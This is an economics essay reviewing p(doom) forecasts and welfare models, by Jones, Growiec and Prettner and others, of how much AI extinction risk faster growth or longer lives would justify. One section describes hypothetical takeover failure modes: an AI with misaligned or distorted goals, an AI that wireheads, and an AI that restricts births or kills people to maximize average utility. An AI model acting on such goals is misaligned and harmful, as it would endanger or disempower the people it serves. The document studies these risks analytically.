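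Growiec and Prettner cite Field (2025), who found that experts disagree on p(doom) partly because some know more than others about the main arguments in AI safety. He describes one camp that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. In the tree, the two camps disagree mostly about takeover. The 2023 AI Impacts survey found higher p(doom) estimates among researchers who had thought more about AI risk.

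People who are already worried have more reason to study the arguments, so the correlation between knowing the arguments and being worried could arise even if the arguments persuaded nobody. It therefore doesn't show that sceptics would worry more if they learned the arguments. The 2022 tournament is better evidence. Its participants spent months exchanging arguments, with prizes for being persuasive, and few changed their minds. The superforecasters had heard the case for concern and still thought extinction very unlikely.

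### Anchors

People guessing an unfamiliar quantity often start from a number they have seen. In a study connected with the tournament, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other rare events. Experts may be less suggestible, but the question they usually get doesn't include those odds, so their answers could be too high.

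Published estimates can anchor later ones. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the general question from the AI Impacts survey. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for human researchers. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk therefore thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, in which case their agreement is not evidence about the risk.

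People may also be repeating one another's figures. Ord's 10% for AI has been in circulation since 2020, and 10% is also the latest survey median and the figure that Hinton found not unreasonable. Agreement among several people gives us more information than one person's estimate if they reached the number independently, but not if they all took it from the same book.

### Keeping score

Nobody can check extinction forecasts the way a weather forecaster can check predictions of rain. A forecaster who says "10% chance of rain" every day can see after a year whether it rained on about a tenth of those days. If extinction happens, no one will be left to compare the forecasts with the outcome, and humanity's survival would be a single outcome compatible with every estimate below 100%.

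Humanity's survival provides evidence about which p(doom) estimates are right, but very slowly. Suppose you trust two forecasters equally. One puts the risk of extinction over the next decade at 10%, and the other puts it at 0.05%, which is roughly the superforecasters' figure spread evenly over the century. If humanity is still here after ten years, your confidence in the first forecaster should fall from 50% to 47%.

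Scoring can also distort the forecasts. Metaculus users earn points for accuracy, but a user who wrongly predicts survival won't be alive to lose any, so she can safely predict survival whatever she believes. Growiec and Prettner quote a warning that this probably makes the site's figures too optimistic. Public statements may have the opposite bias, because alarming numbers get more attention.

Defenders of these estimates point out that averaging many rough guesses can give an accurate answer. This works when people make different mistakes, as when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, but not when they are anchored to the same figure or answer the same misleading question. AI researchers may still be better placed than anyone else to judge how the technology could develop, but forecasting its effects requires different knowledge from building it.

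A better reply is to ask the same forecasters about events we will live to see. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in one event by the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters, and both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. In 2022, superforecasters gave a much lower probability of extinction than experts did, but here they consider serious harm slightly more likely, so their lower extinction figure doesn't simply reflect a lack of concern about AI.

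### What the record shows

Forecasters have so far underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance that this would happen by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%.

Researchers have also repeatedly moved their forecasts earlier. Portfolio reports their median date for a 50% chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. It was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. If the earlier forecasts had been unbiased, the revisions should have gone in both directions. The dates also depend on wording. When the question in the latest survey was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2098.

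This record suggests that superforecasters' p(doom) was too low, because they probably expected transformative AI to arrive later than it will. But the correction may be small. In Growiec and Prettner's illustration of the 0.38% figure, raising only the probability of arrival, from 0.2 to 1, increases p(doom) to 1.9%. For p(doom) to reach 10%, superforecasters would also have to be badly wrong about takeover or alignment, and mathematics contests can't show whether they are.

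## How much extinction risk would faster growth justify?

People who agree on the probability of extinction can still disagree about whether AI is worth the risk. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue rapid progress in AI and when it should stop. He worked out the numbers in an earlier working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), which contains two models. In the simpler one, a planner chooses how long to use a dangerous technology, while in the other the planner faces a single gamble.

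### The stopping rule

While people use the AI, consumption per person grows at rate g and humanity faces a constant hazard rate of extinction, δ. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). The planner then switches the AI off, and consumption stays at its new level forever. To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once.

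Death has a utility of zero, so the planner maximizes the chance of survival times the utility of the survivors:

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Using the AI slightly longer costs δu(c) per year, because everyone loses their utility with probability δ. It also raises consumption by gc per year, and each extra unit of consumption is worth the marginal utility u′(c), so the gain is gcu′(c). The planner should stop when the two are equal. Dividing both by δcu′(c) gives

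v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)c) = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a life-year, measured in years of consumption. If v is 6 and the hazard is 1%, the risk from another year of AI is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. If that year also raises consumption by 10%, it's worth having. The planner should continue until v reaches 10, when the loss equals the gain. Population size and the discount rate don't affect this rule, because they scale the loss and the gain equally.

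Jones puts v at 6 for the United States today. He takes a value of a statistical life of $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 more years to live, so each year is worth $250,000. That is roughly six times consumption per person, which he puts at about $40,000.

With other reasonable assumptions, v could be 4.5 or 11. It would be 4.5 if consumption were $56,000, the 2023 figure, and the value of a life stayed at $10 million. Dividing by 40 also assumes that people value a year of life four decades from now as much as this one. If they discount future years at 3%, the same $10 million makes the current year worth about $430,000, or nearly 11 years of consumption at Jones's $40,000.

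### Forty years of AI or less than five

Jones adds a constant ū to the usual utility function, so that u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), or ū + log c when θ is 1. He sets today's consumption to 1 and chooses ū for each θ so that v(1) = 6. This makes v(c) equal to 6 + log c when θ = 1 and 7c − 1 when θ = 2.

He makes the deliberately optimistic assumption that AI raises growth to 10% a year, five times the usual American rate. He tries hazard rates of 1% and 2%, which he calls "completely made up".

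| Risk aversion θ | Consumption multiplied by (δ = 1%) | Years of AI (δ = 1%) | Total extinction risk (δ = 1%) | Years of AI (δ = 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% | 0 |

With log utility and a 1% hazard, v reaches 10 once log consumption has risen by 4, which means consumption has grown about 55-fold. The planner accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction in exchange for that growth. By comparison, American GDP per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. With θ = 2, v reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57%, because extra consumption loses its value much faster.

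With a 2% hazard, g/δ is 5, which is below today's v of 6, so the planner should stop immediately whatever θ is. The decision changes at a hazard of 1.67%, and nobody can estimate the hazard precisely enough to tell whether it is above or below that. The result also depends on the calibration of v. If v were 4.5 today, a planner with log utility would accept the 2% hazard for five years, and if v were 11, she would refuse even the 1% hazard.

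Making AI safer doesn't necessarily reduce the total risk in this model, because the planner uses safer AI for longer. The table shows the results of Jones's formulas for other hazard rates.

| Hazard per year | Years of AI, θ = 1 | Total risk, θ = 1 | Years of AI, θ = 2 | Total risk, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 940 | 61% | 27 | 2.6% |
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5.3% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4.4% |
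| 1.5% | 6.7 | 10% | 0.9 | 1.4% |

Growth of 10% a year for 940 years is implausible, but the pattern shows that the total extinction risk can exceed the one in three that the log planner accepts. With θ = 2, the total risk stays below about 5%.

The simple model exaggerates the case for AI by making it the only source of growth. People who will get richer without AI have less to gain from accepting the risk. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, lets consumption keep growing by 2% a year after the planner switches the AI off, and spreads the growth and the risk over time. With θ just above 1 and a 1% hazard, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total risk from 31% to 14%.

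### A single gamble

Jones's second model includes ordinary growth from the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. A successful AI either raises growth to 10% or causes a singularity in which everyone's consumption immediately becomes infinite. But deploying AI carries a one-off risk of killing everyone immediately. In the slide presentation *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) calls the choice of whether to deploy it the Oppenheimer question.

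The planner adds up the utility of everyone alive at each date, including people not yet born, and should go ahead if the risk is below

cut-off = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with successful AI)

On a scale where one year at today's consumption is worth 6, total discounted welfare with θ = 2 is 325 without AI, 341.7 with 10% growth and 350 with infinite consumption (a singularity). The highest extinction risk worth accepting is therefore 4.9% for 10% growth and 7.1% for a singularity. The row for θ = 1.5 isn't in Jones's paper but follows from his formula.

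| Risk aversion θ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 17% | 34% | 38% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Infinite wealth adds so little at θ = 2 because utility can't exceed 7 and the average American already has 6. Even if consumption would otherwise never grow, a singularity could add only a seventh of the maximum. Ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway, after discounting, so the planner should accept at most a 1-in-14 (7.1%) risk of extinction. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones says that 10% annual growth would be just as good as a singularity.

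When θ is 1 or less, there is no such ceiling, and the planner should accept any risk below 100% in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and uses only values of θ above 1 in this model.

The ceiling may not be fixed. Houlden cites the economist Philip Trammell's point that infinite wealth would buy a better life today than a thousand years ago, because medicines and electronics now exist. If AI invented products that raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, the singularity cut-off at θ = 2 would rise from 7.1% to 19%. So these results favor caution partly because of the assumption that AI lets people consume more but doesn't create new kinds of things to consume.

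### Is θ = 2 realistic?

The accepted risk depends heavily on θ, so the evidence for θ's value matters a great deal. In Jones's formula, θ also determines how much people's willingness to pay for safety rises as they get richer. A 1% rise in consumption raises the dollar value of a life by θ + 1/v percent, or about 2.2% when θ is 2 and v is 6.

Actual estimates are much lower. Kaplow (2005), in *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion*, reports estimates from labour and product markets that the value of a life rises 0.5–0.6% for each 1% rise in income. He notes that studies of financial behaviour often find risk aversion far above 1, which would imply a much faster rise. *Income elasticity of global values of a statistical life* uses surveys and finds about 0.55% in richer countries and 1% in poorer ones. Even log utility implies 1.2% at today's American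 consumption.

Taken literally, the lower estimates mean that v falls as people get richer, so a planner who had reason to start using the AI would never have reason to stop. But these estimates come from people with ordinary incomes and may not apply to someone 50 times richer. The conflict between estimates still shows that one coefficient can't easily fit both investors' caution and workers' pay for dangerous jobs, let alone attitudes to extinction.

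Jones sensibly rejects θ ≤ 1 because it implies that near-certain death is worth accepting, but this reasoning also weakens the conclusion. If economists choose θ partly because it gives a cautious answer, they can't use that answer as independent evidence for caution. SIEPR reports that Jones regards his results as neither predictions nor recommendations.

A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* went further, arguing that so many coefficients are unknown that the numbers add nothing to a point Jones could have made in words. This is too harsh, because few people would have guessed without a model that infinite wealth is worth barely more than 10% growth, or that longer lives matter so much more than either.

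### Lives against lives

An AI that could raise growth to 10% a year might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones therefore considers a case in which it cuts mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With θ = 3 and 10% growth, the cut-off rises from 1.9% to 26.5%.

Nearly all of this comes from the longer lives. If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2%, the cut-off would already be 25.4%. According to a summary of a talk by Jones from Markus' Academy (2023), a Princeton lecture series, the planner is now trading lives against other lives rather than against consumption. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does, so the ceiling on utility hardly matters.

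The figure of 25% depends on the discount rate. In Jones's baseline, future welfare loses 1% of its weight each year from discounting, after allowing for births, and another 1% from mortality. A constant level of welfare is then worth 1/0.02 = 50 years of present welfare. Halving mortality raises this to 1/0.015 = 67 years, and a 25% risk of losing those 67 years cancels the gain. If the discounting were 4% a year instead of 1%, the cut-off from longer lives alone would be 10%, and with no discounting it would be 50%.

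The calculation also assumes that AI is the only way to live longer. If medicine would halve mortality in 50 years without AI, the cut-off would be about 16% instead of 25%, ignoring consumption.

Caring more about the future can raise or lower the cut-off. Jones lowers the discount rate net of births from 1% to −0.45%. In the singularity case without lower mortality, the cut-off falls from 2.6% to 0.9% at θ = 3, because extinction destroys more future value. But if AI also halves mortality, the cut-off rises to 91%.

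This second result depends heavily on population growth. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and the planner values the extra people. He replies that the effect doesn't need permanent growth. If the same number of people were born each year and each lived twice as long, the planner would accept a risk of up to 50% without discounting, which is still very high but well below 91%.

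Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the mortality argument for people already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and would have 1,400 if it reduced everyone's mortality to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it then increases life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 33%.

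The 97% is the extinction risk at which launching would leave average life expectancy unchanged. Even with a 96% chance that everyone died at once, the average would rise from 40 years to 56. Discounting future years at 3% lowers the break-even risk to about 44%. Bostrom's simple comparison covers only launching now and never launching. He separately examines waiting until the technology is safer.

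People also care about things that a sum of life-years leaves out. In the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a reader objected that people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. The reply was that concern for children does favour going more slowly, but people may also want their parents to live longer, which favours speed. This doesn't answer the objection about the world ending. Many people would presumably refuse to extend their own lives if doing so carried a serious risk of human extinction.

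### Who gains and who risks their life

The value of a life-year depends on consumption, so rich and poor people should want different policies. With θ = 2 and a 1% hazard, everyone wants to stop using the AI once their consumption reaches $63,000, which is 57% above Jones's American average. Someone at half the average would use it for 11 years and accept an 11% risk. Someone at twice the average is already past the stopping point and would never switch it on. Even at a 2% hazard, the poorer person would use the AI for about five years. The result that everyone should stop at once therefore applies to the average American and may not hold for people in poor countries.

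Jones told SIEPR that an extra thousand dollars is worth more to someone poor, so poorer countries may tolerate more extinction risk. The reason is that poor people have more urgent uses for money, not that they value their lives less.

His formula can't be extended to the very poor, though. With θ = 2, a v of 6 for the average American implies that life is worth nothing at about $5,700 a year and is worse than death below that. With θ = 3, the threshold is about $11,000. Much of humanity lives on less than these amounts and clearly wants to go on living. Jones himself gives one reason for doubt, that v shouldn't be below 1, since people would give up a year's consumption in order to be alive and consume.

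The argument also requires poor people to receive the gains. Readers discussing Jones's paper on LessWrong doubted that AI would benefit everyone equally. Suppose a singularity makes one person in ten infinitely rich and leaves everyone else with ordinary growth. With θ = 2 and equal incomes beforehand, the cut-off falls from 7.1% to 0.8%. If those who benefit were already rich, the cut-off would be lower still. Everyone bears the risk of extinction, so a policy would have to give poor people a large share of the new income to make them willing to accept that risk.

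### Uncertain benefits

In both models, AI is certain to deliver its benefits if it doesn't kill everyone. If there were only a 50% chance of faster growth, the cut-off at θ = 2 would fall from 4.9% to 2.5%. If lower mortality were equally uncertain, the cut-off at θ = 3 would fall from 26.5% to about 16%.

This assumes that AI would be dangerous even if it brought few benefits. Jones suspects that the danger and the benefits go together, because the same great intelligence would produce both. If so, AI that brought few benefits might be mostly harmless, and the original cut-off would apply to powerful AI.

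But the danger could arrive before the benefits. Jones argued in 2026 that the weak links that delay the gains from AI may speed up the risks, because someone misusing AI could do great harm by attacking just one, such as the financial system. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post about Jones's work, finds strong reasons to expect only modest effects on growth over that period. If the planner had to accept the extinction risk today but growth stayed at 2% for the first twenty years, the cut-off at θ = 2 would fall from 4.9% to about 2.3%. A catastrophe that came after the boom would raise it.

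### The people who would never be born

Jones's planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to a tenth of the population dying. This is consistent within the model because births are proportional to population, so losing a tenth of the population makes every later generation a tenth smaller. In reality, later births could make up for the loss of a tenth but not for extinction. Jones accepts that many people see extinction as worse, a view that could lead to more conservative cut-offs.

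The second model counts people born later, but at Jones's baseline discount rate, half the value of a constant level of welfare comes from the next 35 years. Anyone who gives equal weight to people living centuries from now would consider extinction a far greater loss. For them, the acceptable risk falls towards zero unless mortality declines or the population grows faster.

AI could also increase the population. Houlden modifies the simple model so that the population grows at rate n while the AI is running, and the stopping rule becomes v = g/(δ − n). A 2% hazard with 1% population growth is then equivalent to a 1% hazard with a constant population, so the planner with log utility again uses the AI for 40 years. If the population growth rate were at least as high as the hazard rate, she would never stop.

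harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a LessWrong post, tries several ways of valuing a larger population. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2%, the acceptable risk is 52% when each additional person counts fully. It is 36% when welfare depends on the logarithm of population, and 8% when the value of additional people diminishes faster. The 36% is doubtful, because it sets today's population to 1, whose logarithm is zero, so the people alive now initially count for nothing. Still, the gap between 52% and 8% is as large as the effect of changing θ, and no data on wages or investments can show how much the creation of an additional person is worth.

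### More than one decision-maker

Harsimony calls the assumption that society can make a collective decision "a big if". Jones notes in his 2025 slides that AI laboratories don't account for the risks they impose on everyone else. He told SIEPR that the entrepreneurs designing AI may also tolerate more risk than the average person. In his second model, a founder with nearly logarithmic utility would accept a 35% chance of extinction for 10% growth. If most people had a θ of 2, they would accept only a 4.9% chance, but the founder's decision could expose them to the higher risk.

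*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should take even riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should. A founder who expects to die within forty years would lose at most those years if AGI caused extinction, but might gain centuries of life if it went well.

Several developers could also each stay within the cut-off but exceed it together. If five companies each took an independent 4.9% risk, humanity would face a total risk of 22%. The later launches would probably add much less to growth than the first. A company that refuses to take part gives up its profits, but its staff and customers are still exposed to the risks its rivals take.

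## What changes if the catastrophe can come later?

Jones models a single gamble in which the AI either kills everyone on arrival or never does. But an AI might also run the economy well for fifty years and then turn out to have a lethal goal that nobody can correct any more. A planner who discounts the future would mind this less than immediate extinction, since people would have had fifty good years first. In the April 2026 revision of their paper, Growiec and Prettner calculate how much less.

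### Welfare with a chance of survival

They start the clock when AI takes over and define welfare as

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) × M(t) × u(C(t)) dt, from t = 0 to infinity

M(t) is the probability that humanity is still alive t years after takeover. It equals e^(−h), where h is the total hazard up to year t. Each year's utility therefore counts in proportion to the chance that people are alive to enjoy it, and discounting reduces its weight further.

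A constant hazard of 1% a year gives humanity a 61% chance of lasting 50 years and a 37% chance of lasting 100. Extinction is eventually certain, and humanity's expected lifespan is 100 years. The future still has value to the planner, because the hazard has the same effect as adding one percentage point to the discount rate. At a discount rate of 3%, a constant level of welfare has a present value of 33 years' welfare without the hazard and 25 with it.

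### Five ways to fail

Growiec and Prettner describe five failure modes, which differ in how they affect M(t). In the simplest, the AI gives no weight to human consumption or survival, and M(t) drops from 1 to 0 at takeover.

In two other failures, an AI tries to provide for people but has a distorted idea of what they consume. The idea could be too narrow, leaving out things like clean air, or too wide, including what machines use up. People could live well for years before the distortion became lethal, so M(t) would stay at 1 until then and drop to 0.

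The side effects of growth can also build up gradually. Growiec and Prettner mention a rising chance of nuclear war or a lethal bioweapon, pollution and climate change, and damage to people's minds from a loss of purpose and social ties. M(t) then declines smoothly, because the hazard rises as the economy grows. An AI that could revise its values would take the new danger into account, but one whose values were fixed before anyone noticed it might do nothing about it.

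Finally, the AI might stop working. It could "wirehead", altering itself to receive unlimited reward without doing anything useful. By then people would depend on robot factories they couldn't operate themselves, and they might have to rebuild from a primitive state. Whether M(t) fell would depend on how well they coped.

M(t) only measures whether people are alive. Growiec and Prettner count permanent disempowerment as doom too, but in their formula utility falls to zero only at death. They also warn that an AI could care about human welfare and still add it up in a way that many people would hate. If it maximized total utility, it might create a vast population whose lives were barely worth living. If it maximized average utility, it might restrict births or even kill people to keep the population small. If it cared only about the worst-off person, it would take from everyone else until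 all were equal. Humanity would survive in each case, so these outcomes don't reduce M(t).

### The risks the planner accepts

The main results use a risk aversion coefficient θ of 1.5 and a discount rate ρ of 3%. Consumption grows by 30% a year after takeover, compared with 1.75% a year and no AI risk without it. The planner should go ahead with transformative AI under these conditions:

- If extinction is certain, it must come at least 196 years after takeover.
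- If the only danger is immediate extinction, its probability must be below 0.28%.
- If there is a 0.003% risk of immediate extinction, and an AI that nobody can correct would kill everyone after 50 years, the probability of such an AI must be below 1.2%.
- If the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, the planner should never go ahead.

One passage in the paper gives the second figure as 0.0028%, but the table, the discussion and the formula all give 0.28%.

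The 196 years and the 1.2% follow almost directly from the size of the boom's benefit. With these settings, the boom raises total discounted welfare by only about 0.28%, so the planner won't accept an expected loss of more than 0.28% of the discounted future. At a discount rate of 3%, everything after year 196 has 0.28% of the weight of the whole future, so the planner would accept losing all of it. Everything after year 50 has 22% of the weight, and a 1.2% chance of losing it is an expected loss of slightly less than 0.28%. The small immediate risk accounts for the difference.

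Growiec and Prettner explain below their table that for θ above 1, the planner would accept a rising hazard only if its link to consumption were too weak for their program to distinguish from zero, so "never" is too strong. By a rough calculation, the hazard could start at 0.004% a year, and the total risk over the first 50 years could be just under 0.4%. With log utility (θ = 1), their table implies a hazard that starts at 0.9% a year, which would give humanity a less than even chance of surviving 50 years.

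In another version of the model, the hazard can't rise above a fixed limit. This hardly changes the planner's decision, because the highest limit she accepts at θ = 1.5 is 0.009% a year.

### Patience

A patient planner (one with a low discount rate) tolerates less risk of delayed extinction because she gives more weight to the years that would be lost. Her tolerance for the risk of immediate extinction depends on θ. The table uses Growiec and Prettner's formulas with 30% growth.

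| Discount rate | Highest immediate risk, θ = 1 | Earliest certain extinction, θ = 1 | Highest immediate risk, θ = 1.5 | Earliest certain extinction, θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 88% | 267 years | 0.08% | 3,570 years |
| 1% | 69% | 85 years | 0.22% | 613 years |
| 3% | 45% | 42 years | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 5% | 34% | 30 years | 0.28% | 118 years |

With log utility, a more patient planner accepts more immediate risk. The utility gap between a world growing by 30% a year and one growing by 1.75% widens every year. Most of the benefit of faster growth therefore lies far in the future, and a more patient planner gives those later years more weight.

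With θ = 1.5, more patience mostly makes her accept less risk, as Jones found for a singularity that doesn't lengthen lives. Even the slower economy gets close to the ceiling on utility, because 200 years of growth at 1.75% multiplies consumption by 33. AI therefore mainly brings forward gains that would have arrived anyway, whereas immediate extinction destroys every later year.

However, the discount rate may depend on the danger. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that people facing extinction become more impatient and so have less incentive to prevent it. In the survival formula, for example, adding a 2% yearly hazard from other causes to a 3% discount rate reduces the weight of the years after year 50 from 22% of the future to 8%. The planner then worries much less about an AI that would kill everyone in 50 years.

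### A year of life worth 430 years of consumption

An acceptable risk of 0.28% is surprisingly low, given that Jones's formula at θ = 1.5 gives 10% for a boom with only a third of the growth rate. Most of the difference comes from how much a year of life is worth in each model.

Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of bare subsistence and start from today's level, C₀. Their results for log utility reveal what C₀ must be. With log utility and no extinction, discounted welfare multiplied by ρ equals ln C₀ + g/ρ, where g is the growth rate. The term g/ρ is 0.58 without AI and 10 with it, so the highest acceptable immediate risk is

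1 − (ln C₀ + 0.58) / (ln C₀ + 10) = 9.42 / (ln C₀ + 10)

Their table gives 45.4% for this case. Solving for ln C₀ gives about 10.76, so C₀ is about 47,000. The same value reproduces their results at other growth rates, discount rates and levels of risk aversion, so it's unlikely to be a coincidence. It's still an inference from the results, but readers can check it against the replication files that Growiec and Prettner published in May 2026.

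If today's consumption is 47,000 times subsistence, an American who consumes $40,000 a year could survive on less than a dollar a year. The number 47,000 lies between Jones's two figures for average American consumption, $40,000 and $56,000, so Growiec and Prettner may have entered consumption in dollars without dividing it by a realistic subsistence level. They introduced that division partly to stop the results from depending on the unit of measurement.

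With their utility function, a year of life is worth this many years of consumption:

v = (C₀^(θ−1) − 1) / (θ − 1)

At θ = 1.5, v is 2 × (√47,000 − 1), or about 430, so an extra day of life is worth more than a year's consumption. At θ = 2, v is about 47,000, so an extra hour is worth more than five years' consumption. Nobody behaves as though they valued life this highly. Jones's value for v is 6, and other reasonable assumptions give values only between 4.5 and 11.

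With log utility (θ = 1), the formula becomes v = ln C₀, which is 10.8 and still within that range, so the high starting level does little harm. It becomes a serious problem when θ is above 1, because people are then so close to the upper limit on utility that extra consumption adds almost nothing to it.

### Resetting the value of life

The calculation is easy to repeat with v = 6. At θ = 1.5, √C₀ has to be 1 + 6/2 = 4, so C₀ is 16. This has the same effect as the constant that Jones adds to utility. For θ above 1, the planner's welfare without extinction, as a share of what she would get from living at the utility ceiling forever, is

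1 − C₀^(1−θ) × ρ / (ρ + (θ − 1)g)

| θ = 1.5, ρ = 3% | C₀ = 47,000 (v = 430) | C₀ = 16 (v = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum welfare without AI | 99.64% | 80.6% |
| Share of maximum welfare with AI | 99.92% | 95.8% |
| Highest acceptable immediate risk | 0.28% | 15.8% |

In the published version, people without AI already get 99.64% of the welfare that any amount of wealth could provide, so a boom can't add much. With v = 6, they get 80.6%, and the boom raises this to 95.8%. The planner then accepts a risk of 1 − 0.806/0.958, or about 16%.

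The same method gives C₀ = 7 at θ = 2 and C₀ = 403 at θ = 1. Here are the results for all three levels of risk aversion, with the discount rate and growth rates unchanged.

| What the planner accepts | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate risk, C₀ = 47,000 | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| Immediate risk, v = 6 | 59% | 16% | 8% |
| Risk of extinction after 50 years, C₀ = 47,000 | Any | 1.2% | None |
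| Risk of extinction after 50 years, v = 6 | Any | 68% | 35% |
| Certain extinction, C₀ = 47,000 | After 42 years | After 196 years | After 379 years |
| Certain extinction, v = 6 | After 34 years | After 63 years | After 85 years |

The rows for extinction after 50 years include the 0.003% risk of immediate extinction. At θ = 2 and C₀ = 47,000, this risk already exceeds the 0.001% limit, so the planner accepts no further risk.

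As a check, putting Jones's own growth and discount rates into the same formula with θ = 2 and v = 6 reproduces his cut-off of 4.9%. The result also doesn't depend on v being exactly 6. At θ = 1.5, the acceptable immediate risk is about 20% if v is 4.5 and 10% if v is 11. Taking subsistence literally, at a dollar a day instead of a dollar a year, would make v about 19 and the acceptable risk about 6%. Even this limit, the least favourable to AI of these alternatives, is 20 times the published one.

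### Could the high value be right for extinction?

Growiec and Prettner could defend a very high value of life by arguing that extinction is worse than the sum of individual deaths. They also cite an evolutionary argument that people should be more averse to shared risks than to equally large risks that each person faces separately.

But a v of 430 makes a year of human life about 70 times as valuable as Jones's figure does, and neither argument leads to that number, which comes from the paper's starting level of consumption. A planner may still judge extinction to be 70 times worse than people's choices about their own lives imply, but the low cut-off then follows from that moral judgement rather than from ordinary risk aversion.

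### Which conclusions survive?

Growiec and Prettner conclude that with θ above 1, the planner would avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it were "almost" completely safe. This conclusion depends on the high value of life. To illustrate Yann LeCun's very low p(doom), they set the chance that the AI has bad goals and the chance of a later failure to correct it at 1% each. In the published version with θ = 1.5, the planner would refuse even this, because 1% is above the 0.28% it would accept.

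With v = 6, she would accept it. She would also accept the 10% and 10% that they use to illustrate Elon Musk's p(doom), if the later failure killed everyone after 50 years. She would refuse the 30% and 50% that they use for Dario Amodei's. At θ = 2, she would refuse Musk's values as well. Whether to stop therefore depends on a person's beliefs about alignment in the corrected model, while in the published one stopping is the better choice under nearly all of those beliefs.

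These limits apply to the probability of doom once AI has taken over. Someone who gives takeover a 50% chance and has a p(doom) of 10% puts that probability at 20%, above the 16% limit for immediate doom.

Risk aversion still matters, but much less than the paper suggests. Raising θ from 1 to 2 cuts the acceptable immediate risk from 59% to 8%, whereas in the published version it falls by a factor of about 40,000. The paper's willingness-to-pay figures change much less, because they use log utility.

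The claim that the planner would never accept a steadily rising hazard does not hold. With v = 6 and θ = 1.5, the planner would accept a hazard that started at 0.14% a year and reached 0.9% after 50 years, for a total risk of 23% over that period. The planner would also accept a constant hazard of about 0.5% a year.

Delay still makes extinction more acceptable to the planner, and how much more still depends on the discount rate. With v = 6, θ = 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, she accepts a 68% chance that everyone dies in 50 years. That chance falls to 19% at a discount rate of 1% and to 5% at a rate of 0.2%. At a discount rate of 5%, she accepts certain extinction after 38 years. Many of the people who would die would be born after the takeover, and the planner gives them less weight only because they live later.

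The corrected limits also depend on how fast consumption could grow without takeover. If it could grow by 10% a year, the acceptable immediate risk at θ = 1.5 would fall from 16% to about 5%.

Longer lives would raise the acceptable risk. Suppose one percentage point of the discount rate reflects people's own mortality, as in Jones's model, and AI halves that mortality. The acceptable immediate risk then rises from 16% to 30%. In the published version it would rise from 0.28% to 17%, so nearly all the value of AI would come from medicine.

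AI could also protect people from other causes of extinction, such as by designing vaccines or enforcing nuclear disarmament. Growiec and Prettner accept that this would favour taking the risk, but add that AI could equally make engineered pathogens and nuclear escalation more likely. They think the danger from AI is several orders of magnitude greater than the background risk it could remove. But if a life-year is worth 430 years of consumption, removing a background risk of 1 in 10,000 a year would be worth more to the planner than raising growth from 1.75% to 30%.

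## How much should society spend to reduce the risk?

Even if AI is coming anyway, a planner can pay to make it safer. Jones (2025) models this as a choice between consuming now and spending to improve the chance of being alive later. In the model, after some years the AI either kills everyone or never will. The planner should keep spending until the improvement in survival odds from another dollar is worth only a dollar.

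### Elasticity, risk and the value of life

This condition can be written as

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income that goes to safety, and δ is the remaining risk of extinction. V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. If η is zero, spending doesn't reduce the risk, so s should be zero whatever the values of δ and V.

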